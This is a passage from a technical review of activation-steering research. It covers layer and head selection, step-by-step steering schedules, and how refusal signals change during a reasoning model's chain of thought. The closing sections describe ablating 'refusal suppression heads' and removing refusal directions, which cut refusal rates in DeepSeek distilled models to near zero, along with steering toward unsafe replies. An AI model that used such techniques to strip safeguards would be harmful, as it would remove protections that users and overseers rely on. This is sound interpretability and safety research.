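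This is a plausible reason why d′ worked for Hundia and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why separability did no better than a random layer for Nguyen and colleagues. Their separability baseline is the share of variance along the steering direction that comes from the gap between the means. For two sets of equal size, this share is

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

D always rises with d′, so the two measures should rank layers in the same order, apart from differences in how the studies scale activations. Hundia and colleagues tuned the steering strength at each layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1 throughout. A well-separated layer might need a different strength. Neither study tested whether this explains their different results.

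The length of the push could also matter in the other comparison. Wang and colleagues scaled every push to the same fraction of the activation's length, but Bhattarai and Alhanai kept each vector's natural length, which links separation and steerability by construction.

The type of output is only a limited explanation. When Hundia and colleagues averaged activations over the reply, layers with a high d′ also worked for free text, so the correlation is not confined to answer letters. The best depth also varies among the multiple-choice results. Bhattarai and Alhanai found the highest average steerability at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layer 44 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, but at layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, which falls within Raj's range for that model. They assigned the answer letters at random when building the vectors, so the late vectors should not simply have promoted one letter. The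 late peaks in those two models remain unexplained, and none of these studies varied the output type, reading measure and push length separately.

### Whether the best layers differ from prompt to prompt

All these methods choose layers once for a whole dataset. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) tested whether each prompt needs its own layers. It used six yes–no persona traits and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, and tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers for every test prompt.

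Their practical method, W2S-Multi, trains a small network to predict the best layers to steer from the prompt's text. A simpler alternative trains a classifier to predict whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait, then uses one fixed set of layers for each answer. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in the probability of the fitting answer on prompts where that probability was below 99 percent before steering.

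| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, one set for all prompts | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best single set on the training prompts | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| W2S-Multi, predicted for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each prompt, given the right answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

The best layers differ by prompt, since choosing the best set for each prompt beats using any single set for all of them. But some of this advantage is guaranteed, because the search picks the best of 4,960 sets after seeing the results. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested prompts with the layers that were best for other prompts with the same right answer, and these worked less well. That result was almost certain too, because a prompt's own set is by definition the best for it.

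In Llama, two fixed sets work about as well as a separate prediction for each prompt, and in Aya they work better. Most of the predictable variation between prompts therefore seems to depend on whether the right answer is "Yes" or "No", which may be specific to this kind of test. The classifier also predicts this answer before any steering, with errors in only 3.4 percent of test evaluations, so on these questions one could use its prediction directly. Free text usually has no such two-way choice to predict.

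The exact choice of layer may matter little here because neighbouring layers can substitute for each other. In the middle layers where steering worked, vectors from different layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. No selection method could change the model's answer on 155 of the 206 test prompts where it strongly favoured the other answer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared W2S-Multi with TopoSteer on their five models. W2S-Multi reached an average probability of 81.3 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long because it first tests steering on labelled examples. Measuring the effects of steering thus gave a larger improvement over TopoSteer than TopoSteer had over LayerNavigator.

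### Causal effects on whole responses

Testing steering on free text is expensive because a person or another model has to judge every reply. Generative causal mediation estimates causal effects without this step. It can also select a few attention heads from across all layers instead of a whole layer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to answer in prose or in verse, and records the model's full reply to each.

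They then run the model on the original prompt, here the one for prose, but replace one attention head's output with its output from the contrasting prompt. Next they calculate how probable each of the two recorded replies has become. The score for head Z is

effect(Z) = log P(contrasting reply | original prompt, Z replaced) − log P(original reply | original prompt, Z replaced)

The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a head can score well by making verse slightly more likely throughout the reply. Arditi and colleagues' refusal metric, by contrast, uses only the first token. The new score depends on the exact wording of the recorded replies, so a head that makes a different poem on the same subject more likely might score too low.

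Replacing one head at a time is slow. A faster method uses gradients to approximate the effects of all heads at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were inducing refusal, making feedback more critical (their measure of reduced sycophancy) and switching from prose to verse. They compared the method with using randomly chosen heads and with using the heads whose activations gave the most accurate probes. The table gives success rates for adding the difference in means at the chosen heads, averaged over the three models.

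| Task | Causal effect | Probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 42% | 31% | 22% |
| Sycophancy | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Verse | 36% | 15% | 14% |

A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. Each rate is an average over ten strengths and twelve shares of the heads, from 1 to 100 percent, so it includes many poor settings. The three methods are identical when all heads are selected, so any advantage must come from steering fewer. With good settings, steering at most 5 percent of the heads succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR-10.7B.

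Causal selection was most useful for verse, where selecting heads with probes worked hardly better than choosing them at random. It was barely needed for sycophancy, where steering a random 3 percent of heads worked every time in one setting. The critical and uncritical sycophancy prompts differed only in whether the user claimed to love or hate a piece of writing. On some tasks and models, steering all heads worked as well as steering the selected few.

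Selecting heads with probes sometimes worked better than selecting them causally. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced each selected head's output with its average from the contrasting prompts, instead of adding a difference, Qwen-14B produced verse 45 percent of the time with probe-selected heads and 20 percent with causally selected ones. The best place to intervene therefore depends on the type of edit, as it did for refusal in the COSMIC experiments.

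Results have also changed for the causal variant that sets a head's output to zero instead of replacing it. In a July 2025 workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues reported that all three causal variants they tried beat both baselines. In the 2026 experiments, the zeroing variant averaged 26 percent over all tasks and edits, below probes (34 percent) and about the same as random heads (27 percent). The full replacement method and its gradient approximation both averaged 40 percent.

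The causal score differs from the probes both in measuring causal effects and in covering every token of the reply, since the probes read only the final token. Hundia and colleagues also got their weakest vectors and least reliable layer choices from the final token. Training probes on activations averaged over the whole reply would show how much of the causal score's advantage comes from measuring causal effects.

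On prompts from other datasets, the best causal selections succeeded in 40 to 80 percent of cases for refusal, 20 to 80 percent for verse and 10 to 30 percent for sycophancy.

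## Language, formality and safety: difference vectors at each generation step

Most steering methods add one fixed vector at every generation step, although the model's context grows with each token. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, computed a separate difference-in-means vector for each step. They steered the language of a reply (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese), its safety and its formality. The difference between contrasting runs stayed almost as large at later steps as at the first, but steering mattered mostly in the first few steps.

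### What each run has in context

The model is Mistral 7B Instruct. Each prompt contains an instruction, four example questions with answers that show the property, and a fifth question without an answer. It is paired with a prompt whose answers show the opposite. For Italian, both prompts contain the same English questions, but one has Italian answers and the other has English answers. There are 30 pairs for each property.

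Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the two prompts, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the parts of the replies that come before step i. The function f gives the outputs of the attention heads at the latest token. The vector for step i is

Δᵢ = (1/30) Σ f(p⁺, y⁺) − (1/30) Σ f(p⁻, y⁻)

Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each generation step yields 1,024 small vectors, one per head. To steer the model, Scalena and colleagues give it a question without examples and add αΔᵢ to the heads' outputs at step i.

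From the second step on, the two runs differ in both their prompts and the replies generated so far. If we treat each word as one token, the contexts for a question about deserts might look like this.

| Step | Italian run | English run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian examples and the question | English examples and the question |
| 2 | the same, plus "Due" | the same, plus "Two" |
| 5 | the same, plus "Due tipi di biomi" | the same, plus "Two types of desert" |

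A large Δ₅ could mean that the examples have given the model a lasting disposition to write Italian. It could also mean that the model is processing Italian words in one run and English words in the other. To separate the two, let v(examples, text) be the average activation for a given set of examples and a given partial reply. Then

Δᵢ = [v(Italian, Italian) − v(English, Italian)] + [v(English, Italian) − v(English, English)]

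Only the examples change in the first bracket, so it measures the disposition. The second measures the effect of text already written, because only the partial reply changes, and it is zero at step 1. Measuring the two separately would require a mixed run, with English examples followed by the start of an Italian answer. Scalena and colleagues compared only the matched runs, so their vectors after step 1 combine both effects.

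Differences in word order also affect the language vectors. By step 5 in the example, the Italian run has reached the noun for "biomes", while the English run has reached "desert". The two safety prompts contain different questions, so the safety vectors may also include differences in topic.

The later vectors can still be useful for steering despite the confound. Adding Δ₅ may lead later layers to continue as if the reply had been in Italian so far, whatever the model has written. But the size of Δ₅ is then weak evidence of whether the model would still favour Italian without the earlier Italian words.

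### The size of the difference across layers and steps

Scalena and colleagues mapped the norm of the first-step vector for every head and layer. In all four languages, the norms were larger from the middle layers onwards. Italian, French and Spanish had similar patterns across heads, while Chinese had smaller norms and a different pattern.

These are raw norms, so some of the rise may reflect larger outputs in later layers. The map also doesn't show which layers matter for steering, because the experiment steers all heads in all layers together.

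For Italian, mostly the same heads had the largest norms at each step, and the norms fell only slightly after the first few tokens. The other properties followed the same pattern. How the norms change across steps is of little help in deciding when to intervene, because the text already written can keep them high even if the effect of the examples fades.

### One vector for the whole reply

A researcher who wants a single vector has to choose which tokens to take it from. A vector from the last prompt token is not confounded by the words of the reply, because the model has not written any yet. An average over the reply covers the stage at which the model shows the behaviour, but it also includes the effects of the words the model wrote.

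Studies of personas (character traits that a model displays) differ in which vectors they use. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts vectors at the last prompt token, at the first generated token and averaged over the reply, but uses only those from the last prompt token, to measure the model's state before generation. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects short answers and their grading, also extracts several kinds but reports results for the average over the reply.

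*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared vectors computed from different parts of the reply and used to make models express particular values. Vectors from only the first, middle or last five tokens steered much less effectively than an average over the whole reply, and in some cases, such as Llama-3.1, they lowered the score for the target value. The paper concludes that information about values is spread across the reply. The result could also be due to noise, since averaging over five tokens cancels less random variation than averaging over a long reply. Averaging five tokens scattered through the reply would help distinguish these explanations.

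Averaging over prompt tokens also helps. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) got stronger steering from vectors averaged over the entire input than from the last token or the persona instruction alone. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging also worked better than the last token for language vectors, and suggested that the last token is too sensitive to position and punctuation.

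The choice of token matters even among the template tokens that end a prompt. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared four of these tokens across 512 concepts and found large differences in steering performance. A weak result from one of them therefore doesn't show that the end of the prompt is a poor source of steering vectors.

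A single vector might also be unsuitable if the best push differs from token to token. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that computes a separate push for each token from its activation and a description of the target concept. The cosine between the pushes for different tokens averaged 0.29, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Pushes were more alike when the tokens were close together, and when both were in the prompt or both were in the reply.

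These steering vectors are learned rather than computed as differences in means, and they show only that a network able to vary its steering vector by token does so. Jin and colleagues argue that effective steering requires this variation. Replacing the vectors with their average would test that claim more directly.

### Steering the first step, every step or with declining strength

Scalena and colleagues compared three schedules. The first steers only at step 1, and the second uses the same strength throughout. The third declines linearly to zero over the M steps of the reply:

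αᵢ = α_max × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

For example, with a maximum strength of 2 over 41 steps, the strength is 2 at step 1, 1 at step 21 and 0 at step 41.

The paper measures how much steering degrades the model's output by using the model's reply to the prompt with examples. It subtracts the reply's perplexity under the original model with the examples from its perplexity under the steered model without them. The table shows the results of steering towards Italian on a request to name two types of desert biomes. The main text and appendix give different perplexity figures.

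| Schedule | Strength | Reply | Rise in perplexity, main text | Rise in perplexity, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 1 | English, "Due to the arid climate…" | 26.75 | 24.51 |
| Constant | 1 | fluent Italian | 2.57 | 1.13 |
| Constant | 4 | nonsensical Italian | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| Declining | 1 | fluent Italian | 2.33 | 1.29 |

Steering only the first step is by far the worst in both sets of figures. Whether the constant or declining schedule performs better at strength 1 depends on the set, so this example doesn't show that either is better.

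The measure also depends on more than fluency. The reply produced with first-step steering is in good English, but its score is poor because the steered model still assigns a low probability to the Italian reference answer. Subtracting the Italian vectors at every step also gave fluent English, but perplexity rose by almost 200,000.

Over the full datasets, first-step steering almost never changed the language. It did well when the target was safe or formal replies, but the model writes those by default. Constant steering worked for all the properties, though high strengths damaged the text. The declining schedule was about as effective and did less damage. Under that schedule, language steering still worked well at high strengths, while steering toward formal or informal text raised perplexity even at low strengths.

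Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reports a similar problem with constant steering, which could make a model repeat a word such as "Since" over and over. He used a faster decline, with t counted from 0:

α(t) = α × (1/(1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here ω and k control how quickly the steering strength falls. For maths problems, he chose a high initial strength that fell to about 1 within eight or nine steps. He also rescaled each steered activation to its original norm, so steering changed only its direction.

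### Setting the strength from the model's predictions

A fixed schedule assumes that every reply needs the same amount of steering at a given step. The dynamic method of Scalena and colleagues measures the need instead. At each step, it computes the next-token probabilities twice, without steering and with steering at strength 2. From each distribution it takes the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, such as 50 percent. It then combines the two sets of tokens and rescales both distributions to cover only those tokens. The strength is the KL divergence between them, with a maximum of 2:

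αᵢ = min(KL(unsteered ‖ steered), 2)

Suppose the candidates for the first token are "Two" and "Due". If the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. A few words later, the reply is in Italian, and both versions give the higher probability to the same Italian word. If the two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without steering, and 0.9 and 0.1 with it, the divergence is about 0.04, so the method applies very little steering.

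The steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. For language, it fell once the reply contained a few complete words in the target language. For unsafe replies, it fell once the model began to comply. The method usually gave the best balance of control and perplexity when steering two properties at once, such as Italian and informality.

The norm of Δᵢ therefore doesn't show the best time to steer. It falls only slightly as the reply grows, but steering's effect on the model's predictions falls steeply. Once the reply is in Italian, the steered and unsteered models make mostly the same predictions about how it continues. All this evidence comes from one model, and Scalena and colleagues used automatic classifiers to judge the replies.

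### Steering one token or five

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether steering could stop after a few tokens. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a difference-in-means vector starting at the last prompt token and stops after a chosen number of tokens. The one-token version acts at the same position as first-step steering in the 2024 experiment.

The researchers tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks were to make replies safe, positive or polite. The other two were to give the final answer to a maths problem in a box or in plain text. They also measured how much steering reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test or on the maths problems.

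Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Steering five tokens usually gave more control than steering one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Steering every token still gave the strongest control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried declining schedules and the dynamic method of Scalena and colleagues. These had stronger effects in several settings, but none was consistently better on both control and accuracy.

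The choice of strength complicates this comparison. Zhu and Zhu selected a strength for each duration from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical activation length, requiring the model to keep at least 80 percent of its original accuracy on a small tuning set. These values are a factor of ten apart, so full steering might do better at a strength they did not try, such as 0.3.

A shorter intervention can also use a stronger push. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, so a later token receives the pushes in proportion to its attention to the steered positions. If it gives equal attention to ten steered tokens, ten pushes of strength 0.1 add as much to the average as one push of strength 1. In general, the matching strength for a single token j is

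β = λ × (total attention to all steered tokens) / (attention to token j)

where λ is the strength used at each of the steered tokens. The formula assumes that steering doesn't change where the head attends. On 100 harmful requests, the predicted strength gave the closest match to full steering among those tested. But it matches only the output of the attention heads, and a close match may also reproduce the damage that full steering does.

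Comparing schedules at the same strength can therefore put brief steering at a disadvantage. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used different ranges of steering strength for different choices of tokens. For a Llama model, the maximum strength was 80 at the last prompt token or at all output tokens, 5 at all prompt tokens, and 3 at every token.

### When a brief push comes too early or too late

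Brief steering can also fail because of its timing. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect (whether an action is complete or ongoing, for example). In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." while the researchers steered it towards the past tense.

| Where they added the past-tense direction | Output |
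|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's sentence | "It was snowing." |
| Last prompt token | "It is snowing." |
| Latest token at every generation step | "It was a day…" |
| Generated token just before the verb | "It was snowing." |
| Generated verb tokens | "It is snowing." |

The model predicts the verb while it processes the word before it. Steering at the last prompt token was too early to change the tense, because the next word, "It", is the same in both tenses, and by the verb it was too late. Steering throughout changed the tense but did not preserve the original sentence.

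Klerings and colleagues saw similar side effects in free writing. Steering at every step gave the right tense in 94 percent of Llama's sentences and 96 percent of Qwen's. But when they steered Llama towards the present tense, three prompts that had produced sentences about the sun or a new policy all produced descriptions of a 25-year-old. Their case study comparing positions used three examples per task.

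Intervening to trigger step-by-step reasoning works best at the first generation step. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told models to answer school maths problems directly, then steered only the first generation step. They compared a difference-in-means vector with selected features from a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

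| Model | No steering | Difference in means | Selected features | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 |

In the Llama model, steering one feature was enough. The effect dropped sharply if steering was applied after the first step, and almost disappeared with a little more delay. Steering ten features together also worked best at the start, but its effect faded more gradually with delay. Some direct answers are only about three tokens long, so late steering may come after the model has already answered.

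This feature steers well but separates the two kinds of prompt poorly. He and colleagues recorded its maximum activation over the first 20 steps of each reply. The mean was 0.10 (standard deviation 0.41) when the prompt asked for reasoning and 0.01 (standard deviation 0.13) when it asked for a direct answer, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. A researcher who selected features by separability alone might have discarded it.

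### Why steering the first step failed for language

The first word often doesn't determine which language the model will continue in. In the desert example, steering the first step produced "Due", the Italian word for "two", but "Due" is also an English word, and the model continued in English. Scalena and colleagues show in their appendix how first-step steering affected the same question in other languages.

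| Target language | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | English, "Due to the arid climate…" | English, "Due to the arid climate…" |
| French | English, "1. Hot and Dry Deserts…" | French, "Deux types de biomes…" |
| Spanish | English, "Dessert biomes are…" | Spanish, "Dos tipos de biomas…" |
| Chinese | English, "1. Hot and Dry Deserts…" | English, "1. Hot and Dry Deserts…" |

The reply continued in the target language when its first word clearly belonged to that language, as "Deux" and "Dos" do, and stayed in English when the first word was a numeral or a word that also exists in English. These results come from only one question, and first-step steering rarely worked across the whole dataset, so a distinctive first word may be uncommon or may often not be enough to change the reply's language.

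Refusal is different because the first word of a response usually determines whether the model refuses. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. In the reasoning experiment, steering changed the most likely first token from a number or a dollar sign to "Let", which often begins an explanation.

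A reply's opening doesn't always determine the rest, though. Scalena and colleagues asked a model how much of an opioid to take to get high, and without steering it refused. When they steered the first generation step towards unsafe replies, it began "To answer your question directly", but the reply was still safe at all five strengths they tried. In Kazei's refusal experiment, too, the model often began like a refusal but then answered anyway.

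The studies also use different models, push with different strengths and steer different parts of the network. Zhu and Zhu did not test language, so it remains possible that a stronger single push would have changed the language more often in the 2024 experiment.

### What carries the effect after steering stops

Zhu and Zhu propose two explanations for how brief steering can have a lasting effect, but their experiments do not distinguish them. The first is that steering leaves a lasting change in the model's internal state. Steering the last prompt token changes the information that attention heads can read from it, and every later token can attend to that token. They prove that, under simplified conditions, changing one token's activation can affect an attention head's output exactly as adding a token to the prompt would. The proof covers a single head and holds all other activations fixed,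 so it shows that this mechanism is possible but not that the model relies on it.

The second explanation is that steering changes the first few words, and the model continues from them as it would from any other text. Kazei's experiment isolates this effect because he added his vector after the last layer, where later tokens could not attend to it. Some of the replies still became real refusals. The reasoning feature also fits this explanation, since its activation peaked early and then decayed even when the model went on to reason at length, although other features may have carried the state forward.

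The results on the maths formatting tasks are harder to explain by the text alone. A push at the start affected how the model wrote its final answer after a passage of reasoning, yet the first word of a solution has no obvious connection with whether the answer is boxed. The push could still have worked through the text, for example by making the whole solution use less mathematical markup.

A researcher could use two runs to separate the effect of the internal state from the effect of the generated text. In the first, they would steer the last prompt token but force the model to begin with the words it would have written without steering. Any remaining effect would have to come from the internal state. In the second, they would leave the model unsteered but force it to begin with the words it wrote under steering, which would measure the effect of the text.

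## Refusal during written reasoning: how the signal changes before the answer

In an ordinary chat model, the first word of the reply usually shows whether the model will refuse. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, with special tokens marking its start and end. The answer comes after the closing tokens, so a refusal signal can be strong at the end of the prompt and gone by the time the answer begins.

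Three groups of researchers have looked for the point where refusal is lost or settled. One places it at the closing tokens, another often in the opening sentence of the reasoning, and the third at the first reasoning token. All three studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B), two small open models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its much larger R1 model.

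### A probe trained at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a logistic regression probe to predict refusal from an activation h in the last layer:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The training activations came from the last closing token, after the prompt and the whole chain of thought. The refused examples were harmful requests, and the answered examples were harmless requests from a different collection. The probe was over 95 percent accurate on held-out examples and also did well on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

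The main text gives 256 as the number of examples used to train the probe, but the appendix gives 256 as the batch size. If both are right, each of the five passes through the data was a single batch, so training updated the probe's weights only five times.

Yin and colleagues then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They rescaled positions to run from 0 to 100 so they could compare chains of different lengths.

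### Rise, plateau and fall

In models with poor safety training, the refusal score on harmful requests rises gradually, levels off during the reasoning and drops sharply at its closing tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It is largely absent in better-aligned models, such as the Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, where the score sometimes rises at the end. During the plateau, the poorly aligned models score about as high as better-aligned models from the same family. Yin and colleagues conclude that these models detect the harm and are set to refuse, but that something suppresses the refusal just before the answer.

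The drop is larger in deeper layers. However, the paper describes only a probe trained on the last layer. If that probe was applied to every layer, the drop could look small in early layers just because refusal has a different direction there, as self-harm does in the experiments of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros.

### Whether the plateau measures refusal

The low score at the closing tokens is fairly easy to interpret, because the probe was trained to predict the reply from that position. The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret, because the probe was not trained on that text. The closing tokens are the same in every example, while the reasoning consists of ordinary words, so activations at the two positions could differ in ways that are unrelated to refusal but still change the score.

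Harmless prompts end with the same closing tokens but show no cliff. This is only a partial check on whether the tokens cause the cliff, because a probability that is already low can't fall much further. Suppose the closing tokens lower w · h + b by 4 on every prompt. A harmful prompt's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.14, which looks like a cliff, while a harmless prompt's score would fall from 0.05 to 0.001, which would hardly show on a plot. Comparing the values before σ is applied would avoid this problem.

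The plateau could also reflect harmfulness rather than refusal. The probe's training data contained refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the same combination that made Arditi and colleagues' direction hard to interpret. Some evidence suggests that the two signals diverge over time. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined verbalized thoughts of a medical model as it read requests. Safety concerns appeared for 11 of the 14 harmful requests it refused, all six harmful requests it answered, and none of the 20 harmless requests. The sample is small, but the result shows how a model could represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning without being about to refuse.

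The probe's accuracy on JailbreakBench doesn't resolve the doubt, because that test used the same token position as the training data. In the paper's most useful test, Yin and colleagues cut the chain of thought early, inserted the closing tokens and made the model answer at once. The cliff became smaller and the model refused more often. This supports their claim that the model is closer to refusing earlier on, without relying on probe readings from the middle of the reasoning. But it also suggests that refusal weakens gradually as the reasoning goes on. If it were lost only at the closing tokens, the amount of reasoning before them should matter little.

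Another solution is to measure the difference anew at each position. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* for four models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They compared last-layer activations from runs that ended in refusal with those from runs that ended in compliance, separately for harmful and harmless requests so that harmfulness doesn't confound the comparison. They measured the difference with the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steerability.

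The ratio was high at the first reasoning token, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end. So the outcome was hardest to read in the region where Yin and colleagues found their plateau. This is further reason to doubt that the plateau shows a stable intention to refuse. But the ratio may fall only because the words vary more in the middle of the reasoning than at either end, which increases the variance in its denominator.

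### Attention heads that lower the score

To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues took what each attention head adds to the residual stream at the closing tokens and passed it through the probe on its own:

contribution = w · (the head's addition) + b

A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative contributions, and Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads. Because the probe was trained on the last layer, the calculation ignores what later layers do with a head's output, so it is probably more accurate for late heads than for early ones.

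They then switched these heads off by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off 3 percent reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent, and switching off 10 percent more than doubled the refusal score. They did not generate replies with 10 percent of the heads off, because removing too many can make the text collapse. The paper is ambiguous about what the percentages refer to, but they are probably shares of all heads, in which case 3 percent is about 31 of the 1,024 heads in R1-8B.

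The heads affect refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that they act at the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues scaled down each head's output across the whole sequence, so the edit could also have changed what the model wrote in its chain of thought. They also didn't report how often the edited models refused harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the heads suppress refusal in general or only refusal of harmful requests.

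### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

Switching off heads can harm other abilities and requires special software, so Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose data for fine-tuning. They measured the drop for each training example by subtracting the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning, then fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest drops. The table compares this method with other ways to select from the same collection of about 40,000 examples. MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and all results are percentages.

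| Selection method | Examples | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench (R1-8B / R1-7B) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (R1-8B / R1-7B) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (R1-8B / R1-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| All examples | about 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| Judge model | 5,616 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
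| Largest drop | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7 percent in the abstract and 1.3 percent in the introduction. The first figure fits the results, since 700 of 40,000 examples is 1.75 percent. The rate of harmful answers is also inconsistent, falling below 5 percent in the introduction but ranging from 3 to 6 percent in the results.

Selecting examples by the drop therefore works nearly as well as using all the data and reduces accuracy on other tasks less. It is unclear how much the selection itself contributes, because the comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples. Choosing examples with a high plateau would help even if the plateau reflected harmfulness, because the method would then pick requests that the model represents internally as harmful but answers anyway.

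### Regenerating the reasoning from each sentence

A more direct way to find where refusal is settled is to measure how often the model refuses when it continues from different points in its reasoning, instead of examining activations. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* with R1-7B, R1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first three learned to reason by imitating larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, and it learned to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

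They first checked whether the reasoning affects the outcome. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the reasoning affects the outcome, answers from the same chain should vary less than answers from different chains.

| Model | Average standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Average standard deviation, answers from one chain |
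|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. For example, if one of 25 answers complies, the standard deviation is 0.20 over all the answers but averages 0.08 within the five chains. Individual prompts give stronger evidence of an effect. On one request, R1-8B refused every time after three of its chains and complied every time after the other two, which is very unlikely by chance.

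Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts per model that showed this all-or-nothing pattern. They kept the first sentence of a reasoning chain, regenerated everything after it ten times and scored the answers, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. In R1-8B, the variation in scores fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually.

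Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one request, the average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.00 after one opening sentence and 0.98 after another. In R1-7B, the same two sentences led to scores of 0.13 and 1.00. Openings that described the request as something another person was asking for tended to lead to refusal. The two models may have inherited these associations from R1, though Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1 itself.

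This result covers only the selected prompts, which the model refuses after some reasoning chains and complies with after others. When a model always refuses or always complies, the outcome may be settled before the reasoning starts.

### Prompt-level and reasoning-level directions

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two difference-in-means vectors per layer. For the prompt-level direction, they averaged activations over the template tokens at the end of the prompt, and compared prompts that the model nearly always refused with prompts that it nearly always answered. For the reasoning-level direction, they averaged activations over the whole chain of thought, and compared chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance. All the prompts are harmful or borderline, so these vectors should reflect refusal more specifically than vectors computed by comparing harmful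 and harmless requests.

They tested each direction by removing it from every layer and token, as Arditi and colleagues had done in chat models. The table gives each direction's source layer, with normalized depth in brackets, and the percentage of refusals on 487 held-out prompts.

| Model | Prompt-level layer | Reasoning-level layer | Refusals, unedited | Refusals, prompt-level removed | Refusals, reasoning-level removed |
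|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 15 (0.47) | 23 (0.72) | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| R1-7B | 17 (0.61) | 21 (0.75) | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
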